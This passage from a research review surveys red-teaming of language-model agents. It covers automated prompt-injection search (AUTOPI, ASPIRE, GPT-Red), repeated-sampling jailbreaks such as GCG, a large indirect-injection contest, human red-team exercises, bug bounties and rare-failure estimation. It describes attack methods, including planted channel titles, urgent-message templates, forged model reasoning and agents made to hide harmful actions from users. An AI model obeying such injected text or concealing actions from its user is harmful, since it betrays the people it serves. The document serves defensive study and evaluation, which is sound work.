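If the two separate searches ran the same number of tests, the exploit search had about 14% more successes, but almost four times as many per vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis cite these results to show that success and coverage can rank searches differently. They quote the figures correctly, but the experiment's design exaggerates the contrast. When run alone, the exploit search worked only on candidates from a preliminary study of the agent's tools, so it had no source of new ones. The success rates also appear to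 come from the AgentDojo benchmark alone, and the vulnerability counts from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn, combined.

A simple mixture of the two searches should succeed between 40.0% and 45.5% of the time. The combined search did better, probably because exploring finds weaknesses that the exploit search can then reproduce, which raises the success rate without necessarily adding vulnerabilities. It also found 96 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 from exploring alone. This increase is harder to interpret because two searches that each propose eight tests per round can run twice as many tests as one, and He and colleagues don't say whether they corrected for this. If they didn't, doubling the number of tests added only 15 vulnerabilities.

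Most of the variety is in consequences and environments. The 96 vulnerabilities include 43 consequences but only six injection methods, so ASPIRE's coverage is quite different from coverage of the PIATLAS techniques. In one successful test, the planted text was the title of an empty Slack channel, and the agent took email addresses from the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. This test might not count as new under PIATLAS, which doesn't take entry points into account.

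Counting vulnerabilities can also change which defence looks best. He and colleagues tested PI-Guard, a classifier that flags injected text, and MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task hidden and looks for actions that don't depend on that task. PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON left fewer vulnerabilities, 78 compared with 84 for PI-Guard. All six injection methods still worked against both defences.

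ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with those of most other attackers. Two published attackers succeeded in less than 1% of attempts against the same agent, but their user tasks were fixed, while ASPIRE chose both the consequence and the user's request.

### Refining a template or sweeping a taxonomy

AUTOPI gives a cleaner comparison because the scenarios are fixed and the number of attempts is known. Damianakis and Psounis ran it on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, was the target and also wrote the attacks.

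The deep search starts from AgentDojo's own template, which presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent should act on first. If this fails, the attacker keeps rewriting it, using a judge model's diagnosis of why earlier versions failed. The wide search also tries the template once. It then writes an attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques and reworks every failed attack three times, which gives

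$$1 + 132\times 4 = 529$$

attempts at most. Both searches stop at the first success in a scenario.

| Search | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, unchanged | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Sweep without reworking | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Sweep with reworking | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Refining the template | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| Both searches, with 601 attempts for refining | 1,130 | 70.6% | 32 |

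Refining the template broke many more scenarios than the sweep did in the same number of attempts, apparently because the template was already close to something that worked. Refinement also stayed close to the template, and 99% of its successful attacks still used at least one of the template's techniques. All 20 techniques that worked during refinement had appeared by the 100th attempt. The sweep had found 24 working techniques by its 100th attempt and later found seven more.

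Which search is more useful depends on what the team needs to know. Refining the template for 601 attempts broke 68.2% of scenarios, and adding the whole sweep raised that by only 2.4 percentage points. A company that wants to know how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break would therefore learn little from the sweep. But the sweep found twelve working techniques that refining the template didn't, which matters to a company deciding what to repair.

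Refining loses its advantage if the starting template is bad. The unchanged AgentDojo template had broken none of the 41 scenarios in the IPI Arena benchmark. Refining it broke 12, and the sweep broke 14. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, each search broke six of 97 scenarios, and the unchanged template had already broken four. Damianakis and Psounis say that AUTOPI's success rate against this model was 20% to 50% higher than other adaptive attackers', but the difference is only one or two scenarios.

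### Does the shared taxonomy explain the result?

The sweep has a built-in advantage in coverage because its attacks come from PIATLAS, which Damianakis and Psounis also use to count techniques. They took several steps to check how much this matters.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack without being shown which attacker had written it. A label counted if at least two calls agreed on it. Only 73% of the sweep's successes received the label of the sub-technique the attacker had been told to use, so the labels don't simply repeat the instructions. Still, an attack written from a definition may be easier to recognise than the same technique in another attacker's text.

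Damianakis and Psounis also compared AUTOPI with attackers that don't use the taxonomy. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks, and Climbing the Hill learns through reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. With the same computing budget, Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios, about twice as many as the sweep. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so they compared random samples of equal size. If an attacker has $N$ successes and technique $t$ appears in $m_t$ of them, the expected number of techniques in a sample of $k$ is

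$$\sum_t \left[1-\frac{\binom{N-m_t}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that a sample misses technique $t$. With 788 successes and samples of 98, a technique that appears in only one success has a 12% chance of being in the sample, while a technique that appears in every success is certain to be there.

The other check uses no taxonomy. It measures the average embedding distance between attacks, again without their goals, so higher numbers mean more variety:

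| Attacker | AgentDojo: techniques in 98 successes | AgentDojo: embedding distance | IPI Arena: techniques in 8 successes | IPI Arena: embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep with reworking | 22.9 | 0.47 | 8.8 | 0.61 |
| AUTOPI, refining the template | 14.9 | 0.41 | 7.4 | 0.51 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 16.9 | 0.57 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 13.5 | 0.52 |

On AgentDojo, the sweep's lead over PIMiner is much smaller than the lead of 31 techniques to 22 that Damianakis and Psounis report for all successes. With a different embedding model, PIMiner leads at 0.53 and the other three are almost equal, at 0.48 to 0.50. But about a quarter of the sweep's successes are the unchanged template, which it always tries first, and these copies make its attacks look more alike. In the scenarios that the template doesn't break, the sweep leads with both embedding models and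 covers 26.0 techniques in 132 successes, compared with 20.8 for PIMiner.

On IPI Arena the order reverses, and PIMiner covers almost twice as many techniques as the sweep, mainly because its attacks there combine 5.2 techniques on average and the sweep's only 1.6. The model that writes AUTOPI's attacks also declined some of the goals in IPI Arena, so the sweep tried fewer sub-techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis reduce the AgentDojo results to eight successes per attacker, PIMiner leads there too, and the sweep overtakes it only from about 60 successes.

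This reversal comes from a weakness in the measure, which counts every technique in a successful attack, even those the attack didn't need. The AgentDojo template alone counts as five techniques. Eight attacks with one or two techniques each get a lower score than eight attacks with five each, but they may be more informative for a developer who wants to know which techniques are dangerous.

### Short attacks and the cost of combinations

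The sweep's successful attacks had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill. An attack on an undefended agent evidently doesn't have to be long or elaborate to succeed. But AUTOPI calls for a single short line, so the search didn't test whether longer attacks would do better. The attacker with the longest texts also broke the most scenarios. No experiment varied length while keeping the attacker the same, so this could be due to its training rather than the length.

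AUTOPI's sweep used one sub-technique at a time. Trying every pair of the 132 sub-techniques would take 8,646 attacks per scenario, and every set of three would take 374,660. A team that wants more complex attacks therefore has to give up systematic coverage or choose a small set of promising techniques to combine.

### Repeating the same input

An attacker can also go deeper without changing the attack at all, by sending the same text again and hoping for a different reply.

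Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how to divide computing power between improving a jailbreak and collecting more replies to it. If an improvement step costs $c_{\text{opt}}$ and a reply costs $c_{\text{reply}}$, an attacker with budget $B$ can choose any number of steps $T$ and replies $N$ with

$$T\,c_{\text{opt}} + N\,c_{\text{reply}} \le B .$$

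GCG, one of the methods tested, uses a model's internal gradients to improve an attack string. Each step takes as much compute as generating 92 replies, so a run of 250 steps takes as much as generating 23,000. Testers usually collect only one reply at the end, though another 100 would add only about 0.4% to the compute used.

On four open models with up to eight billion parameters, Beyer and colleagues found that 100 to 200 replies was the most efficient number to collect for matching the harm from the usual method. Even larger numbers were better for getting more harmful replies. With equal computing power, collecting more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. It also changed which model looked safer. With one reply per request, the GCG attack got a harmful reply on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, it got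 at least one harmful reply on 87% of requests to Gemma and 79% of requests to Llama.

Some methods that appear to refine an attack may succeed mostly by making more attempts. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from later steps with the first prompt and found consistent improvement only for GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR. The other methods gained most of their extra success from additional replies.

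But repeating the same request has limits. With no jailbreak, 50 replies per request were enough to get harmful content from Llama 3.1 8B for 46% of requests, and 1,000 replies were enough for 65%. If every request had the same chance of success on each reply, 1,000 replies would have been enough for almost all of them, so some requests must be much harder than others. Changing the input helped more than adding replies. When GCG was used to optimise prompts to make the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible, 50 replies were enough for 84% of requests.

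In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) test each harmful request many times but look for a broad range of replies. Most replies are similar refusals, so generating all of them in full wastes computation. Their method starts many short partial replies and extends only those that look promising and differ in meaning. They report about the same success as large-scale ordinary sampling while using 8% to 29% of the computation.

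More randomness does not always increase success. Hajra and colleagues found that success kept rising as they made Qwen2.5-7B's wording more random. Beyer and colleagues found that success on Llama 3.1 8B peaked, then fell sharply as the replies became incoherent. The difference may be due to the model or to the range of settings.

AUTOPI's main experiments don't include this kind of depth, because Damianakis and Psounis set Qwen3.6-35B to choose the most likely word each time. An attack that works once in 50 runs at normal settings would usually count as a failure in these experiments. The best split between new attacks and repeats is probably also different for agents. A GCG improvement step takes much more compute than a reply, but every attempt on an agent requires a complete run of the agent, and writing a new injection adds only one short call to a language model. Trying a new attack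 therefore takes little more compute than repeating an old one, which favours variety.

### What defenders learn from narrow and broad attack sets

A model trained on a narrow set of attacks could remain exposed to everything else. Damianakis and Psounis report that training a model on additional attacks, which clustered on two templates, raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

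The figure comes from a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks and on attacks from an automated attacker that had settled on two templates. The numbers are correct for one attack family, from the InjecAgent benchmark. But across all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The success rate of an adaptive search also fell, from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on narrow attacks therefore made the model more resistant to attacks overall, although it failed for one family and lowered the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 61.9% to 49.5%.

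The pilot also can't show that narrowness caused the increase. The "before" figures seem to belong to the model without any of this training, since the accompanying results for user tasks match those of the undefended model. A fair test would compare training on the narrow set with training on an equally large varied set. The increase itself may be noise, because a rise from 25.7% to 30.7% would be only seven extra successes in a test of 140 cases.

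The same study also trained defenders as part of its comparison of attackers with and without a diversity reward. At five points in each attacker's training, the researchers trained a new defender on that attacker's latest attacks and tested it on another unseen family. The success rate against the defender rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without the diversity reward and fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with it. The change is in the expected direction, but the final difference is only five points, and the two runs started 30 points apart. Results varied so much between defenders that one run of each kind is not enough to measure the benefit of diversity.

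Hajra and colleagues report a larger difference for varied replies. After safety training with unsafe replies from their method as negative examples, the success rate was 24%, compared with 36% for examples from ordinary sampling and 41% for examples from an older method for generating varied text. Their method also finds more unsafe replies within the same limit, so some of the benefit may come from the number of examples rather than their variety.

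Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, so it is still unknown whether the sweep's 31 techniques make better training material than the larger number of successes from refining a template. They do cite a jailbreak study that kept the size of the training set fixed and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the set covered more attack skills, which is more direct evidence for variety than the InjecAgent figure. They also cite a case from Anthropic involving a gap in the entry points covered. Early versions of a model that had learned to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation.

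Training a defender to reason about its actions can help it generalise, as can more variety in the attacks it sees. In the Qwen3-4B pilot, the researchers also trained a version of the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's task. The average success rate of the unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of the adaptive search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. These improvements are much larger than the five-point difference at the end of the diversity experiment. The email assistant could stop both the bank letter and the fake system notice by checking whether the user asked for a payment, even if it had seen only one of them in training.

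## Human exercises, contests and bounties

Most of the automated attackers described so far started from a scenario that a person had written. That person had chosen the harm to test for, the route of the attack and the action that would count as a success, for example a wrong payment prompted by an email. People still attack models by hand in company exercises, public contests and bounty programmes, and the rules strongly influence what participants find.

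### What people contribute

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. Testing everything by hand had become impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that rewrites prompts, runs known attack methods and scores the replies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation shouldn't replace people, who still have to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet.

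The team starts with a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the email assistant, it would start with money leaving the account and list everything that could lead to this, including a badly secured payment service. A team that starts with a collection of jailbreaks would probably never look at the payment service. In one of Microsoft's operations, on a product that processes video, the weakness was an outdated software component. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made video file and reach internal resources without tricking a model.

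In another operation, team members played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking about self-harm. The testers had to judge whether the replies might hurt a person in that state, even though the conversations contained no attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that using models as judges works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team used specialists.

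The company chose these examples from its own work. The report doesn't include a count of the findings that depended on human judgement or a comparison with the results of a fully automated test. Its case for using people is strongest for choosing what to test and weaker for writing the attacks, because automated attackers have improved a lot since the report appeared in January 2025.

### Open-ended and assigned tasks

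In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, people could attack the model however they liked, and a small group of them wrote most of the attacks. *STAR* gives several reasons why attacks tend to cluster like this when people explore freely. People go for weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit, and rewards for harms that are easy to identify encourage this. Their attacks also reflect their own experience, which is a problem if they have similar backgrounds. Hiring more attackers may not help, since they can all pick the same weakness.

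*STAR* tested the alternative of assigning tasks. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a Google model, following instructions that a program had assembled at random. The instructions specified which rule of a safety policy the model should break, how aggressive the attack should be and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group to target. Participants chose the topic, and the researchers paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

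Random assignment lets testers learn more from a small number of tests. Suppose the testers of the email assistant have four goals, five entry points and 34 techniques, which gives 680 combinations. If they assign each combination once, every technique appears in 20 tasks and every entry point in 136. They can then compare entry points fairly well, but they can't tell whether one technique works unusually well through a particular entry point, because this would take several attempts at the same combination.

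*STAR* used this approach to study combinations of race and gender. The model's failure rate for a combination was not simply the sum of separate race and gender effects, and the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An open-ended exercise might hardly have covered some of these combinations.

It is less clear that assigned tasks lead to wider coverage. *STAR* compared its conversations with samples from Anthropic's exercise and from an event at DEF CON, both of which gave participants more freedom. The researchers sorted all the conversations into 20 themes by their embeddings. The shares below follow from their counts:

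| Exercise | Three most common themes | Share of conversations in these three themes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, explicit creative writing, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and questions about AI training, personal and financial data, passwords and account security | 43% |
| STAR (assigned tasks) | Gender and race bias, racism, medical topics | 56% |

By this count, STAR's conversations were the most concentrated, but on subjects that the researchers had assigned. Conversations in the other exercises clustered around themes that nobody had set as the main target. *STAR* therefore claims more control over what people test, without more clustering overall. This claim is uncertain because the exercises also differed in their models, participants and dates. The paper acknowledges that it compared existing datasets and didn't run a controlled experiment.

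The same counts show that none of the three exercises came close to covering what users complained about, whether testers explored freely or were assigned tasks. The researchers included a sample of real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Two themes, advice and work with images or software, made up 44% of these conversations but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. Part of the reason may be that STAR's testers couldn't upload files, and many of the flagged replies may have been merely unhelpful.

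*STAR* warns that fixed instructions may also make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggests that they treat the instructions as starting points. The annotators' backgrounds mattered too. Those from the targeted group said that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. However, attackers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than others.

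### Is red teaming too vague to assure anything?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is. The exercises differed in their goals, their participants and what they disclosed. Only half published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

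They also describe a dilemma about instructions. Vague instructions avoid steering people towards problems that the organisers already expect, but they can also produce findings with little relevance to real use. Time makes this worse. Crowdworkers and visitors at events typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept to areas where harmful replies were easy to get, while some expert teams worked for six or seven months. (This is not independent confirmation of STAR's account, because both papers rely heavily on Anthropic's 2022 exercise and on DEF CON.)

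Feffer and colleagues concede that, in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also limit their criticism to what is publicly known, since companies may do better work in private. As a remedy, they offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as what the threat model is, whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker, and who is responsible for repairs.

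Bullwinkel and colleagues respond to some of the scepticism about red teaming. They think no amount of testing can guarantee that a system is safe, and that the aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a common dataset.

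This reply defends red teaming as a way to find faults, but largely accepts the criticism that it doesn't prove safety. If a tester gets the email assistant to pay a stranger, the company learns something useful even if the instructions were vague. But if 50 testers find nothing in an afternoon, the company learns very little unless it knows what they tried and how often. The rule of three can't help, because nobody has specified which population of attacks the result applies to.

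### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Public contests usually have much more exact rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran in 2025, with AI developers and British and American government institutes as partners. For a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The contest produced the IPI Arena benchmark, on which Damianakis and Psounis later tested AUTOPI.

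The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In each one, an AI agent is working on an ordinary task, and the contestant can put text in one fixed place, such as a product review or a code comment. The text has to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent also has to hide this from the user in its final message. Contestants knew which action they had to cause and could see the conversation up to the point where their text appeared. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers rarely know this much. The organisers hid the models' names and put the models in a different order for each contestant, so that reputations wouldn't decide which ones people attacked.

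The results depend heavily on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5% of attempts, but contestants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

The number of successful attacks on every model grew at a roughly constant rate until the contest ended. Contestants may have kept finding new weaknesses, or they may have kept reusing old ones. The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to an earlier attack's on the same model and scenario, so changing a comma made it count as new. When they later grouped successful attacks by their embeddings, the largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which presents the situation as a simulation. All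 63 came from the same person, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity. Prizes and a much harder task apparently didn't prevent the concentration seen in Anthropic's exercise.

The contest recorded lucky successes as well as reliable ones. Contestants could try an attack repeatedly and submit it after seeing it work, and the organisers judged each submission only once. When the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A single rerun can't show whether half of the attacks always work and the other half never do, or whether they all work half the time. The difference matters to developers because an attack that always works is easier to study and probably more urgent to fix.

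### People compared with GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from this contest to compare people with GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trained against many defenders. They replaced the human attacks with new ones written by AI attackers and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, did about as well as people when it had a single attack and no chance to test it. It did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than people.

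Human contestants may have been at some disadvantage. GPT-5.1 joined only in the contest's second main round, so they had less time to learn its weaknesses. The contest's statistics also count every exploratory attempt, including those by beginners, which lowers the human success rate, while GPT-Red can test many drafts before it submits a final version. Comparing GPT-Red with the ten best contestants, with the same number of queries for both, would be more informative. Even so, GPT-Red's lead is large enough that an organiser with fixed scenarios should probably start with an automated attacker.

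Because the scenarios were fixed, the comparison tested how well each side could write attacks, but not how well it could find new places to attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still be better at finding them. Any such advantage may not last, since ASPIRE already designs whole scenarios automatically. So far, though, it has used only a few injection methods.

The contest also suggests that GPT-Red rediscovered forged model reasoning rather than inventing it. Contestants used forged reasoning in 13,878 attempts in 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3%. It is unclear who used the technique first, because GPT-Red is newer than any model in the contest but its precursors date back to GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's versions may also be more elaborate.

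### What stored attacks can still test

OpenAI also replayed human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6. None of them worked, though the grading program wrongly counted one as a success. But when GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, just under 4% of attempts succeeded.

The two results are compatible. Contestants wrote the stored attacks for older models and refined them by watching how those models reacted, but had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and some of these probably resembled what people had tried. Suppose the stored set contained 2,000 attacks. With no successes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the success rate, less than a twenty-fifth of the rate for fresh attacks. The limit is correct, but it applies only to more attacks of the kind that people wrote for other models in 2025.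 The Rainbow Teaming experiment showed a similar gap between held-out attacks and a new search.

The 4% figure may be too high for a real product, because the test left out safeguards outside the model. It may also be too low for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. A person with a different style might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never exposed. A new contest against GPT-5.6 would show whether this is true, and would be more informative than rerunning the old attacks.

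Stored attacks can still reveal old faults that return, but they become outdated, so Gray Swan plans to hold the contest regularly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. It also keeps most of the successful attacks private. The 95 it has published all worked on an open model, but none worked on the closed models.

### What a bounty pays for

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the faults they report, usually without a fixed end date or set scenarios. In 2026 OpenAI opened a safety bug bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it rewards reports of design or implementation issues that lead to material harm. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* lists hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and threats to account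 integrity among the problems the bounty covers.

OpenAI's rules for reports of hijacked agents require that an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and that the behaviour recurs at least 50% of the time. This minimum makes reports easy to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. If an attack works once in 100 tries, the company needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and it may receive many reports that are wrong.

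The rule excludes only some rare failures. In the notation used earlier, the bounty sets a minimum for $p(x)$, the chance that an input leads to a failure, but not for $q(x)$, the input's share of ordinary use. An attack text that no honest person would ever write can therefore qualify if it works in at least half of the attempts. A text that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, even though a thief who sent it to 10,000 customers could expect 1,000 payments.

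A threshold also affects how people spend their time. Someone has good reason to keep refining an attack that works 30% of the time, which adds depth, but will probably drop one that works 1% of the time, and the company may never hear about it. The 2025 contest instead required only one success, so its records include many attacks that failed when the organisers reran them.

A bounty could avoid both problems by requiring researchers to report how many times they tried an attack and how many times it succeeded. A researcher might report three successes in 300 attempts, and the company could check those counts against its own logs without repeating all 300. It could then pay according to the success rate and the damage that one success would cause. This would take more work than applying a simple threshold, and a company with few reviewers may reasonably decide to prioritize reliable attacks.

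### An exercise designed for novelty

Suppose the company behind the email assistant has 20 testers for two weeks and wants them to find attacks it doesn't know about yet. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the following plan than for others.

1. **Automate the known attacks first.** The company runs its stored attacks and an automated attacker before the testers arrive, and tells them which attacks already work. The testers then earn nothing for reporting the bank letter again. Microsoft's experience supports this step, and it is cheap. But no experiment has shown that people find more new attacks when the known ones are already out of the way.

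2. **Assign roles and areas.** One tester plays a supplier who can send invoices, another a colleague who can edit the shared calendar, and so on. A few experienced testers get no assignment and may propose new scenarios, since this is where people seem most likely to find something that automated attackers miss. STAR is good evidence that assignments control what people test. It doesn't show that they lead to more new techniques.

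3. **Allow time for refinement.** Each tester keeps an area for several days instead of an hour. The direct evidence comes from automated attackers, since AUTOPI broke more than six times as many AgentDojo scenarios by refining a template as the unchanged template had. For people, there is only the observation that crowds with little time chose easy targets, while experts with months explored in more detail. The experts differed in skill as well as time, so the comparison can't separate the two. Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd open-ended instructions and more resources, but none of their six cases had tried this.

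4. **Give duplicates a low score.** The first success with a technique through a given entry point might earn 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on. The total for that combination can then never exceed 20 points, however many versions a tester submits. Under this rule, the 63 attacks built on the simulation template would have earned no more than two new findings if they had all used one entry point. People should judge what counts as a duplicate, because automated attackers have learned to fool automatic diversity scores. The evidence for this step is indirect. Rewards for variety can change what automated attackers do, but *STAR* notes that nobody had applied incentives of this kind to people who red-team generative AI.

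5. **Record success counts.** The company runs every successful attack another 20 times from the same saved state and reports the result as, for example, 3 out of 20. The original success doesn't count, because the company chose the attack for rerunning only after it had worked. Attacks that never work again stay in the records, since they may be examples of a rare failure. The failed reruns in the 2025 contest are direct evidence that a single success says little about how reliable an attack is.

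The company could also use the exercise to collect some of the missing evidence. It could randomly divide the testers into two groups and give only one of them assigned areas and lower scores for duplicates. After two weeks, judges who don't know which group wrote each attack would count the techniques in equal-sized samples of successful attacks from each group. With ten people in each group, one very skilled tester could decide the result, so several companies would probably have to repeat the test before anyone could rely on it.

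## Estimating the probability of rare failures by sampling

If an attack works about 15% of the time, rerunning it 20 times gives a rough estimate of its success rate. But 20 runs give almost no information about a failure that happens once in ten million readings, such as the email assistant miscopying an account number.

Suppose a failure has probability $p$ and a team runs $n$ independent tests. The team expects $np$ failures, and its estimate of $p$ has a relative standard error of

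$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

Estimating $p$ with an error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures. If $p$ is one in 10,000, the team needs a million tests. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if $p$ is one in a billion, the team needs about $10^{11}$. With far fewer tests, the team will usually see no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit but no estimate. Two older statistical methods, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can estimate $p$ with far fewer tests.

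### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the team draws replies from an altered version of the system that fails often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original assistant writes reply $y$, and $A(y)$ the probability that the altered one does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of the original is

$$\mu = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y A(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{A(y)}\,h(y).$$

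The right-hand side is an average over replies from the altered version, in which each failure counts with the weight $w(y) = P(y)/A(y)$. The team can therefore draw $N$ replies from the altered version and calculate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

This works only if the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original assistant makes a wrong payment once in 10,000 readings of some email, and the altered one does so half the time. In the ideal case, every failing reply is exactly 5,000 times as likely in the altered version, so each has a weight of 0.0002. The team draws 1,000 replies from the altered version, finds about 500 failures, and gets $500\times 0.0002/1{,}000 = 0.0001$, which is the true rate. The relative error is about 3%. An error of 10% would take only 100 replies, compared with a million from the original assistant.

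Real alterations don't raise the probability of all failures equally. Suppose half of the wrong payments come from miscopied account numbers and half from paying the wrong invoice. The alteration causes miscopying in half of replies but reduces invoice mistakes to one in a million. A typical run of 1,000 replies then contains only miscopied numbers and gives an estimate of 0.00005, half the true rate. About one run in 1,000 includes an invoice mistake, which has a weight of 50 and raises that run's estimate to about 0.05, or 500 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over endless runs, but that doesn't help a team that does only one.

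Yang and colleagues express the problem in a formula. If $r$ is the share of the altered version's replies that fail, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures. In the ideal case, $r$ is 0.5 and $\chi^2$ is zero. With the neglected invoice mistake, $\chi^2$ is about 125,000, and an error of 10% would take 25 million replies. That is 25 times as many as plain sampling needs.

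Long replies make the weights less stable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token were 5% more likely under the original than under the altered model, a 50-token reply would have a weight of about 11, and a 500-token reply about 39 billion.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million is the same as six successive steps of 10%:

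$$10^{-6} = 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1 .$$

To use this method, the team needs a score for how close the assistant came to failing. One possible score is the probability the assistant assigns to making a payment when it reads an email.

The team draws 1,000 ordinary emails, scores them and keeps the top 100. The lowest score among these becomes the first threshold, and about 10% of all mail scores above it. A program then makes small random edits to the 100 emails until it has 1,000 again. It rejects any edit that takes the score below the threshold, and uses a rule to accept or reject the others so that the emails stay representative of ordinary mail above the threshold. The team then keeps the top 100 again and repeats the process. After five rounds, the 1,000 emails represent the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. If 100 of them cause a wrong payment, the estimated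 failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

This takes 1,000 tests at the start and 900 in each of five later rounds, or 5,500 in total. If all the emails at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, which plain sampling would need over 18 million tests to match. Edited copies resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

A score that shows only whether the assistant paid is useless here, because nearly all emails would tie at zero. Splitting can also miss a failure if an email's score stays ordinary until one last edit makes it dangerous, because the program will probably have discarded its earlier versions in the first round.

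### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The earlier formula for the failure rate per email was $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the share of ordinary emails that are exactly $x$ and $p(x)$ is the chance that the assistant fails after reading $x$. Some studies hold one input fixed and estimate $p(x)$. Others choose a reference distribution $q$ and estimate how often inputs drawn from it cause a failure. In most of the latter studies, the model always gives the same reply to the same input, so $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1.

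A result of one in 10,000 can therefore mean two different things. If it is $p(x)$ for one email, sending that email often enough will eventually cause a wrong payment. If it is the rate over ordinary mail and the assistant's replies never vary, one email in 10,000 always causes a wrong payment and the rest never do.

### How often one input leads to a failure

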